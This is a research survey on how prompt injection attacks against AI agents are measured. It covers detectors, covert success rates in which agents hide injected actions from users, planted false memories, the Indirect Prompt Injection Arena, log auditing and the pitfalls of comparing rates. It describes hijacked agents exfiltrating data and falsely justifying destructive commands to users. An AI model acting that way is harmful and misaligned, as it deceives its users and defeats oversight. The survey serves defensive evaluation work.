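Researchers often measure stealth by the miss rate of a trained classifier, which can pick up patterns that no keyword list contains. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called DataSentinel on emails meant to plant a false memory in a personal assistant, and the detector missed 91.59% of them. That result applies to one detector and doesn't show how the emails would look to a person. It also means little without the detector's false-alarm rate.

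Matched data let researchers measure both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues ran their detection tests on 9,175 pairs of pages, one with an attack and one a control. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) used README files, which explain how to install software. They tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models on files with and without injected instructions. Neither the scanners nor the models detected the injections reliably without flagging too many clean files.

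A detector can also label inputs correctly for reasons that have little to do with danger. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes whether an injection is present from whether the attack succeeds, and notes that a detector trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones may respond to attack wording alone. Its alerts then indicate how much a text resembles earlier attacks, so it can flag an injection that the agent would ignore and miss one that the agent would follow.

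Some studies ask a language model to rate how harmful an input is. In STAC, the judge rated fewer than 2% of the prompts harmful. These ratings don't measure whether an input looks ordinary. A request to forward invoices to a mailbox looks harmless, but it would still surprise a bookkeeper who knew the supplier. A newspaper report about a poisoning describes serious harm, yet is ordinary in a folder of press cuttings. Harmfulness ratings suit attacks that hide a dangerous goal, but they can't replace comparing the input with the documents that normally arrive.

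### Why a good detector can still bury its users in false alerts

In the earlier web-scan example, a weak detector raised mostly false alarms because attacks were rare. A much better detector has the same problem. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary inputs.

| | Attacks | Ordinary inputs | Total |
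|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are correct, so staff would have to check about 112 alerts for each attack they found. On a benchmark where half the inputs are attacks, 98.9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. For half of the company's alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

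The example also assumes a better detector than is possible when attacks closely resemble ordinary inputs, because the total variation bound then rules out such a wide gap between the two rates. A company could raise the alert threshold, but it would then miss more attacks.

### What people notice in the text

The most direct test is to show people the altered text and see what they say. Few researchers have done this for attacks on agents. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people from a European university, mostly computing and engineering students, three README files each with injected instructions. They asked participants to point out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, without mentioning security.

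None of the 15 identified an injected instruction as suspicious. About 24 of the 45 reviews (53.3%) noted nothing abnormal, 18 (40%) mentioned only grammar or unnatural phrasing, and 3 (6.6%) expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate but did not locate the injection.

Kao and colleagues describe this as a detection rate of 0%, which is accurate but applies only to readers who had no reason to look for an attack. The researchers framed the task this way to avoid prompting suspicion. That framing suits a developer who skims a file before installing something, but not a reviewer who has to approve changes to the file. With 15 participants, a true detection rate as high as 18% would still produce no detections in one study out of twenty. The comments about phrasing are also hard to interpret. If some of them concerned the injected sentences, those participants noticed that the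 text was odd but didn't think it might be an attack. Comparable reviews of clean files would help to settle this.

Other studies collect ratings instead of relying on unprompted comments. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which concerns texts that push a product up a list of recommendations, participants saw two manipulated texts at a time and chose which was more fluent, which was more persuasive and which looked more artificial or adversarial. Such comparisons can show that one method reads better than another, but not that either text would pass as ordinary, because one would win even if both looked strange. The comparison also left out a method whose language was obviously unnatural, so it covers only attacks that had already passed an informal inspection.

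Any human rating applies to the text the person saw, which may not be the text the agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a website operator could send an injection only to particular AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else. Even a careful reader of the harmless page would not find the injection.

### Covert and overt success

For the reply, Lee and colleagues split the attack success rate in two. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the injected task succeeded in run $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the agent's final reply reveals the injected task or its effects. Over $n$ runs, the covert success rate (CSR) and the overt success rate (OSR) are

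$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-a_i), \qquad \mathrm{OSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i a_i, \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{CSR} + \mathrm{OSR}.$$

In the earlier example of 100 altered invoices, 24 copies reached the attacker's mailbox. If 18 of those agents replied with only a summary and the other six also mentioned the email, the CSR is 18% and the OSR is 6%. The covert share of successes is 18 out of 24, or 75%. The covert share can be high even when the CSR is low. For example, an attack that succeeds once in a thousand runs and stays hidden that once has a covert share of 100% and a CSR of 0.1%.

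Lee and colleagues tested five attacks on the 949 AgentDojo pairs. On Llama-3.3-70B with no added defence, an existing attack called ChatInject and their own attack, ICoA, had almost the same success rate. The table gives percentages.

| Attack | ASR | CSR | OSR | Covert share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatInject | 32.14 | 2.63 | 29.51 | 8.2 |
| ICoA | 32.46 | 23.81 | 8.65 | 73.4 |

A user who read every reply could have noticed about 280 of ChatInject's 305 successes, but only about 82 of ICoA's 308. Judged by ASR alone, the two attacks would seem equally serious.

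Lee and colleagues also ran 544 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent, an older test of agents that use tools. ChatInject succeeded in 250 cases (45.96%) and ICoA in 213 (39.15%). But the replies disclosed all of ChatInject's successes and only 52 of ICoA's, so ICoA had more undisclosed successes, 161 compared with none.

A defence can lower an attack's success rate but leave successes that are mostly covert. Task Shield, which blocks tool calls that don't serve the user's task, cut ICoA's success rate on Qwen3-235B from 55.43% to 11.17%. CSR also fell, from 36.04% to 10.75%, so the user was much safer overall. But the covert share of the remaining successes rose from 65% to 96%, so when an attack did succeed, the reply almost never contained a warning.

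The share of successful attacks that were covert also varied with the kind of task. Without a defence, 26% of ICoA's successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini were covert in the banking suite, compared with 53% in Slack. Lee and colleagues suggest that the banking figure is lower because banking actions often produce confirmations, which the model then reports.

All four models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest systems may disclose attacks at different rates. The figures are therefore better evidence that ASR and concealment can diverge than of how often current agents hide an attack.

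#### How the judge decides

A program can check whether money moved, but deciding whether a reply discloses the transfer requires reading the reply. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, giving it the user's request, the attacker's goal and the final reply. It labelled a reply overt if the reply mentioned something that came only from the injection (such as the attacker's account number), described an action outside the user's request, or referred to an extra step. They instructed it to favour the covert label in doubtful cases.

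To check the GPT-4o judge, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 and two people label the same 500 successful attacks, 100 for each attack method. The two people settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o labelled 198 replies covert, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 214 and the people labelled 201. For each attack method, GPT-4o's count matched the human count or was one lower, so the instruction to favour "covert" doesn't appear to have inflated CSR.

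However, matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. The counts for the five methods could have been the same even if GPT-4o and the people had agreed on only 73 of the covert replies. That much disagreement is very unlikely, but reply-by-reply agreement figures would rule it out.

The people also had an easier task than a user would, because they were looking for disclosure. A user who skims a long reply may miss a sentence about an extra email. "Overt" therefore means that the reply gave the user a chance to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that users do notice. It used interviews and tests to study how people supervise AI agents, with no attacks involved. In its first study, of 12 people, participants could describe times when they had checked an agent's work less carefully, but they might not recognise such a lapse while it was happening.

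A covert reply can still make a user suspicious if the agent does the user's task badly. Qwen3-235B completed 89.69% of the user tasks with no attack and 35.09% under ICoA. Many users would have received a wrong or unfinished answer that didn't mention the attacker's task. Some would have investigated, and others would have blamed the agent and tried again.

#### When the user asks what happened

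Whether a reply discloses an attack depends partly on the question. In their study of false memories, Zhang and colleagues separately measured whether the agent stored the false memory, whether its visible reply showed any sign of it, and whether the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. They tested 56 cases on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps notes between sessions, using GPT-5.4 as its model.

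| Percentage of cases | Ordinary request | User also asks what the agent checked and did |
|---|---|---|
| False memory stored | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| Reply gives nothing away | 82.1 | 7.1 |
| Later behaviour affected | 87.5 | 48.2 |
| All three | 75.0 | 1.8 |

Adding a one-sentence question from the user removed most of the concealment but much less of the damage, because the agent still stored the false memory in two thirds of cases. The user would have had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Users also cannot ask such a question when the assistant works on a schedule with nobody present.

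A model's reply style also affects whether the user can notice an attack. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases when the user was present, but its replies showed no sign of the attack in only 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that it often wrote its reasoning into the visible reply. A model that left its reasoning out would look better to most users, but its replies would reveal less about an attack.

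### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to both succeed and leave an acceptable reply. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. The reported rates exclude the four scenarios that came from a pilot round. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

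A program called the tool judge checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model called the prompt judge scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the reply passed if every score exceeded 7. The organisers based that threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. The threshold is slightly ambiguous because the published scoring guide describes a 7 as a success. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 2 used only the prompt judge and 7 used only the tool judge. In those seven, the prompt judge did not score the reply, so a success does not show whether the attack was concealed.

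Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were highest for tool use, at 4.82%, followed by computer use at 3.13% and coding at 2.51%. The models are from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning off. The organisers asked vendors to disable any separate filters.

#### What the rates count

The success rate is calculated over all attempts. If a participant saw the agent's reply and chose not to submit, the attempt counted as a failure. The rate therefore depends on how people experimented. Someone who needs 200 tries to defeat a scenario has a success rate of 0.5%. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at that rate over about 12,000 attempts, but participants still defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

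Testing models on a fixed set of attacks gives very different success rates. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model that could process them. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher because every attack had already worked on some model. Attacks didn't always work again even on the model they had first defeated, so a single success doesn't show that an attack is reliable.

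The attackers had unusual advantages. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could revise a text after reading the reply. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, which is reasonable as a comment on what the attackers knew. But the results average over all attempts, including beginners' mistakes and abandoned ideas, so they aren't an upper bound in the ordinary sense. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

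#### Why these rates are not CSR

CSR and the Arena's success rate count different things, so they are not directly comparable, even though both combine a harmful action with a check on the reply.

| | CSR in Lee and colleagues' study | Success rate in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| What one trial is | one of 949 fixed pairs of tasks | one attempt that a participant chose to make |
| What the attacker knows | no system prompt or tool definitions | the conversation and the exact target action |
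| Revision after a failure | none | as often as the participant likes |
| What the reply must do | not reveal the injected task | meet the scenario's criteria, if the scenario has a prompt judge |

The last row shows the largest difference in meaning. In one of the Arena's coding scenarios, the agent had to run a destructive command and justify it to the user as routine maintenance. A reply that mentioned the command and gave a convincing false reason for it could earn full marks. Lee and colleagues' judge would probably label the same reply overt, because it describes an action the user never requested. A reply can thus meet the Arena's criteria by hiding only that the action was an attack, but it must hide the action itself to count toward CSR.

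The closest Arena figure to the covert share is the proportion of harmful actions that also passed the prompt judge. It was about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants were trying to get replies that concealed the attack and could withhold attempts that didn't produce them, so these figures aren't neutral estimates of how often the models conceal an attack.

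The competition did not measure whether the injected text looked ordinary, and many successful texts clearly didn't. In one group of 63 near-identical attacks, the attackers told the model that it was inside a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A person who found that text in an email would be unlikely to mistake it for marketing. These attacks belong in the bottom-right cell of the invoice table, where the input is blatant and the reply is acceptable.

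### Later discovery and action logs

An attack can come to light outside the agent's final reply. A customer who sees nothing odd in the reply may find an unknown transfer on next month's bank statement. The copied invoice leaves no such trace, and the company might never learn of it. Both cases count the same under CSR. Lee and colleagues tested single requests and note that a user might spot an attack later in a longer conversation. To measure later discovery, a study would have to record how long it takes and whether anyone can still reverse the damage by then.

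Studies can also have people watch the agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent called Operator on eight more. Participants watched a recording of the agent's actions and could skip ahead to show that they disagreed. Letting the recording play counted as approval. The same design would work for prompt injection and would measure whether people notice an attack, instead of asking a judge whether they could have, but it would still need a way to distinguish approval from inattention.

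Most agents log their actions, and the log can expose an attack that the agent's reply doesn't mention. Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. Automatic auditors also have trouble with them. When Zhang and colleagues gave complete logs to AgentDoG, a model trained to find unsafe behaviour, it missed 93.46% of their attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

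Pinjari and Paul Saint-Germain (2026) published 12,536 synthetic logs in *AgentDrift* and labeled each of the 71,024 steps. A step is benign, an injection point (the agent reads an attacker's instruction that it will later follow), hijacked (the agent serves the attacker) or a failed injection (the agent reads the attacker's instruction and refuses it). The logs cover 5,536 successful attacks, 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are legitimate runs whose content resembles an attack.

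In the invoice example, the agent might find the supplier's email (benign), open the invoice (injection point), send the copy (hijacked) and then look up the purchase order (benign). An investigator could work out which document to distrust and which action to reverse from these labels, but not from a verdict on the whole run.

Pinjari and Paul Saint-Germain tested a simple statistical model that used only surface features of the logs. It detected 55.4% of the successful attacks, but the rate varied widely between patterns.

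| Pattern | Order of steps after the benign start | Attacks found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | injection point, then hijacked to the end | 88.0 |
| Delayed execution | injection point, benign steps, one hijacked step, benign steps | 23.1 |
| Partial hijack | injection point, one or two hijacked steps, benign steps | 8.2 |

The invoice run is a partial hijack, a pattern this model almost always missed. Most of the log in such a run records the user's own task, and one unwanted email among several useful actions changes the log as a whole very little. The model also flagged failed attacks nearly twice as often as ordinary runs, which suggests that it responded partly to the injection itself and not only to what the agent did.

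Pinjari and Paul Saint-Germain used a language model to screen their logs, but it misclassified hard negatives, so they also audited 1,200 logs by hand. A single open model generated all the logs under fixed rules, and real logs may be messier or contain clues the synthetic ones lack.

The rarity of attacks makes log monitoring even harder, as it does input filtering. The simple model's published scores imply that about 78% of its alerts were correct, in a collection where 44% of the runs are successful attacks. If its test data had the same share of attacks, its false-alarm rate was roughly 12.5%. Among 1,000,000 runs with 100 successful attacks, it would detect about 55 attacks and raise about 125,000 false alerts.

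## When results from different agents can be compared

If one team reports that attacks succeed against its agent in 40% of trials, and another reports 65% for a different agent, the figures alone don't show that the second agent is less safe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of attacks on AI systems often make comparisons that no sensible medical trial would make. A trial wouldn't compare the three-year survival rate on an old drug with the two-year rate on a new one, however many patients it enrolled.

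### What a rate estimates

A measured attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define it. The success criteria $s$ state which responses truly count as a success, the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints. With one try per goal, the estimand is

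$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R;P) = 1\big],$$

where $P$ is a harmful request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $R$ is the system's response under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. An experiment can only approximate these terms. It uses a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge $J$ in place of $s$.

A fair comparison requires that the estimands match closely enough for a difference between them to be meaningful, and that each measured rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. A larger sample helps with neither requirement, because it only makes the estimate of whatever the study measured more precise.

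Even the list of requests can be a poor substitute for $\mathcal{D}$. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had written to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found one request that would clearly break the policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A high success rate on those ten requests is therefore weak evidence about safety.

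The framework was built for jailbreaks, in which a model answers a prompt. Applying it to agents means adding to the conditions: the tools the agent can call, its permissions, the contents of its memory when a trial starts, and whether a person approves its actions. A claim about benign-looking attacks also needs an inspector and a view. Let $b$ be 1 if that inspector, given that view, accepts the input as ordinary. Researchers could then report either of two rates:

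$$\Pr[s=1 \text{ and } b=1] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr[s=1 \mid b=1].$$

In the earlier example, 24 of 100 altered invoices led to a copy in the attacker's mailbox. If a bookkeeper would accept 60 of the 100, and 15 of the 24 copies came from those 60, the joint rate is 15% (15 of 100) and the conditional rate, among accepted invoices, is 25% (15 of 60). Two studies could therefore report 15% and 25% even if their results were identical. A company that wants to know what share of attacks get past both its bookkeeper and its agent needs the joint rate. The conditional rate is more useful for studying how the agent handles text that looks ordinary.

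### One try or many

If each try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of $k = 392$ attempts succeeds is 98%. The number 392 comes from the paper that introduced the jailbreak method Generation Exploitation, which reported a success rate of 89% for that method and 31% for an older one, GCG. Generation Exploitation got 392 sampled responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response per request. Some of the gap may reflect a better method, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

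Repetition alone can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to the Llama 2 7B chat model and sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes output more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one response as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A new attack that gets 50 tries should therefore be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

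Two agents with the same average attack success rate per try can have very different results after many tries. For example, one agent might follow an injection 10% of the time on every task, while another always follows it on one task in ten and never on the rest. Both have a single-try rate of 10%. After 20 tries per task, the attacker would have succeeded at least once on about 88% of the first agent's tasks but only 10% of the second's.

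Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that real scenarios also differ in difficulty. SuperAlign, reproducing figures from Anthropic's tests, gives a success rate against a computer-use agent of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If each independent attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success in all of them. All 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios, so the chance must have been much lower in some scenarios than in others.

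### When the judge makes different mistakes

Judges can distort a comparison even when the estimands match. Let TPR be the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures are enough to calculate the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each system.

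| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True successes recognised (TPR) | 90% | 76% |
| Failures counted as successes (FPR) | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 60% | 46% |

Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems. If researchers know both error rates for each system, they can recover the true rate:

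$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This gives 50% for both systems. When TPR and FPR are close, small errors in either change the corrected result a great deal.

Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe style of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error on other models.

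The same formula applies to a judge that decides whether an agent's reply conceals an attack. Let $c$ be the true share of successful attacks that the reply conceals, $h$ the share of those that the judge labels covert, and $f$ the share of disclosed successes that it wrongly labels covert. If the check on the attack itself is accurate, the expected covert success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSR}] = \mathrm{ASR}\cdot\big[h\,c + f\,(1-c)\big].$$

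Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against each of two agents, and each agent conceals half of the successes. In the other half, the first agent discloses the extra email in its opening sentence, and the second mentions it in the last row of a long table. The judge recognises 95% of concealed attacks for both agents, but it misses 5% of the first agent's disclosures and 35% of the second's. The measured CSRs are 20% and 26%, although the true CSR is 20% for both.

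Lee and colleagues compared their judge's counts with human labels for each attack method, which helps to justify comparing the methods. Comparing the agents would require the same check for each agent. This is especially important because Lee and colleagues told the judge to label doubtful replies covert, which could make an agent that writes vaguely look more deceptive than it is.

### The same tasks with an incomplete request

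An attack's success depends on the user's wording as well as on the model and, as the earlier results showed, the tool descriptions and agent software. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo's tasks and ran each with a complete request and with one that lacked a necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date. The agent could not look up the missing detail, so it had to ask the user. In the main comparison, the attack text arrived in an ordinary tool result when the request was complete, and in the answer to the agent's question when it was not. The table gives attack success rates in percent for four of the ten models.

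| Model | Complete request, attack in tool result | Incomplete request, attack in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.1 | 24.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2 | 35.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions. The two conditions differ in both the request and the place where the attack text arrives, so the other models' results don't establish that asking questions makes an agent far more vulnerable.

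Sehwag and colleagues also changed only the request, from complete to incomplete. When the attack was in an ordinary tool result, the incomplete request raised success rates against the Gemini models by 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points, made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, and lowered the rates for DeepSeek V3.2 and two Qwen models. When the attack was in the user's message, the effect ranged from a rise of 25.4 points for Qwen3-32B to a fall of 20.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7. No single correction could therefore convert results from complete requests into results for incomplete ones.

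For the Gemini models, most of the large increase in the table must come from the new route. That route also requires a stronger attacker. Someone who can edit a supplier's invoice usually can't write part of the user's answer to a question, so o3's 34.0% doesn't measure the danger from an altered invoice.

Agents' behaviour affected which scenarios counted. Sehwag and colleagues excluded cases in which an agent did not use the question tool to ask for the missing detail, but an agent that asked in ordinary text first got a reminder. DeepSeek and the Qwen models asked in only about 55% to 73% of cases, so their rates could be based on a different mix of tasks from those of a model that always asked. The gap and the ranking of the models remained when the team compared only scenarios in which all ten models had asked.

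### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test gives every agent the same attack texts, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise them. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis ran both kinds of test on AgentDojo. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Adaptive attackers succeeded in 24.4% to 84.1% of scenarios against Qwen but in no more than 6.2% against Haiku.

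The fixed test understated the difference between the models, making Qwen look about two and a half times as vulnerable as Haiku. With CtH, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the success rates were 84.1% against Qwen and 5.2% against Haiku, a ratio of about 16, even though CtH had 100 attempts per scenario against Haiku and 41 against Qwen. The exact ratio is uncertain because the Haiku figures come from a sample of 97 scenarios, in which the standard attack succeeded four times and the best adaptive attacker six times.

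Damianakis and Psounis argue that robustness depends on the worst case, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attacker restricted to a class of techniques $c$. If a test includes only some classes $S$ out of all classes $\mathcal{K}$, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{K}} R_c.$$

Leaving attack classes out of a test can make an agent look safer but never less safe, so the gaps in benchmark coverage described earlier matter when comparing agents.

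An adaptive attacker can also overlook a technique available to it. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google in which adaptive attackers had 150 attempts per scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out against a general attacker in 60% of the scenarios. Against one that had to disguise the source of its text in a particular way, it held out in just 36%. The general attacker's result evidently understated the model's vulnerability.

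Calling a test "adaptive" therefore doesn't specify how it searches for attacks or how much computing it uses. With the same 529 attempts per scenario, Damianakis and Psounis's tool succeeded against Qwen in 67.0% of scenarios when it kept revising one strong starting text, and in 42.9% when it first tried every technique in their taxonomy. The broader search, however, succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 20 for the narrower one. Attempts can also take different amounts of computing. When the researchers gave attackers the same total amount of computing, one could make 32 attempts per scenario and another 529.

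According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defended versions of Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases, so revising an attack doesn't always help. Fixed attacks are still useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness, because every version of the agent is tested with the same texts.

### How developers report injection tests

AI companies publish their own injection results in system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection, averaged over queries, rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the corresponding attack success rate for Sol, 3.77%, and notes that such figures are not the probability of a breach in real use. Astra's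 equivalent rate is 0.21%.

Anthropic has published attack success rates per attempt and per scenario. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes the May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8. The per-attempt rate was 31.5% without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

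The table converts several developers' results into attack success rates.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Added safeguards | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, third-party content | successful queries | stated only for the jailbreak tests | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | successful attempts | off | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | successful attempts | on | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | scenarios defeated within 200 attempts | off | 78.6 |
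| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | scenarios defeated within 200 attempts | on | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, tool use | scenarios defeated within 150 attempts | not given | 40 |

Ranking the companies by the last column would be a mistake, because the rates depend heavily on the choice of unit. If every query independently carried Astra's 0.21% risk, an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 392 queries. The risk probably varies between queries, so this calculation can't convert Astra's rate into a scenario rate. The safest comparisons are within one test, such as Astra with Sol, or Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards.

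The attackers also differ. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. In OpenAI's test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. An Anthropic system card has separate sections for external testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws.

One company's tests may count fewer outcomes as a successful attack than another's. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an email attack succeeds if the agent discloses sensitive information without permission. The test would not count an attack that made the agent delete the user's files instead.

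Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the arena.

### What a common benchmark can standardise

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, has tried to standardise jailbreak testing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then disguised by known jailbreak methods. Each test is a single exchange of text. The benchmark excludes agents that use tools, so its scores can't be applied to them, but parts of its design can be used to test them.

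Models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised versions of those requests, so the jailbreaks raised the unsafe response rate by 7.57 percentage points. An agent study can measure the effect of an injection in the same way, by running each task with and without it.

Results from different versions of the same benchmark also may not be comparable. An earlier version of this benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the later version's smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

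On a set of responses labelled by people, their judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses in the benchmark, even if every model had been safe. It flagged only 18.65% of the responses to disguised requests, so its error rates must have been different there, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. Researchers would need to label a random sample of each system's responses from the same test.

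Testing a system that was used to build the attacks can also bias a ranking. Maple and colleagues used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to generate one attack and to choose among attack settings, and later discovered that they were also testing it. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated how much the jailbreaks weakened the model. An agent study could have the same bias if the attacker practiced on only one of the agents being compared.

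### Two objections to standard measurements

Publishing a definition of success encourages developers to tune their systems to the test, and high scores on a familiar test may not carry over to new attacks. OpenAI, for example, retired two older injection tests after recent models had saturated them. But most of the risk comes from fixed attack texts and a known judge, and researchers can publish a definition without publishing either. MLCommons releases its scoring rules and its judge's error rates, but keeps the attack texts private and lets authorised reviewers inspect them. OpenAI takes another precaution in its jailbreak tests by drawing half the prompts from an attacker that did not supply training data.

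When the attacks are kept secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are any good. Developers can also tune an agent to a definition of success that is too narrow. If an attack succeeds only when the agent emails a document to a stranger, a developer can remove the email tool and leave the calendar, which carried the attacker's message in one of the runs described earlier. A better definition counts any route by which the document reaches the stranger. Developers could still pass by making an agent refuse everything suspicious, so the test must also measure useful work.

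The other objection is that one demonstrated attack proves a system vulnerable, whatever the attack's success rate. This is correct, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such demonstrations from their argument. A company that learns that a public GitHub issue can be used to leak its private repositories should fix the problem without waiting for a measured success rate. For some kinds of harm, a single successful attack may justify not deploying the agent.

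A demonstration can't show that one agent is safer than another, or that a repair has made successful attacks rarer. If testers attack one agent for a month and another for an afternoon, finding a flaw only in the first is little evidence of which is weaker. When testers find no flaw, they also need to report an upper limit on the success rate. After 100 independent trials with no successes, the true rate could still be about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

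### A reporting sheet for two studies

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose estimands that support the comparison they want, check that the test cases fit the definition, and report the judge's errors for each system and attack. The sheet below applies this advice to two invented studies of the altered invoice. It adds the details needed for agents and benign-looking inputs, along with the denominator and success condition, which Shahriar and colleagues ask every study to state in their survey.

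| Item | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 12% | 60% |
| Agent | model A; file and email tools; no user approval | model B; file and email tools; no user approval |
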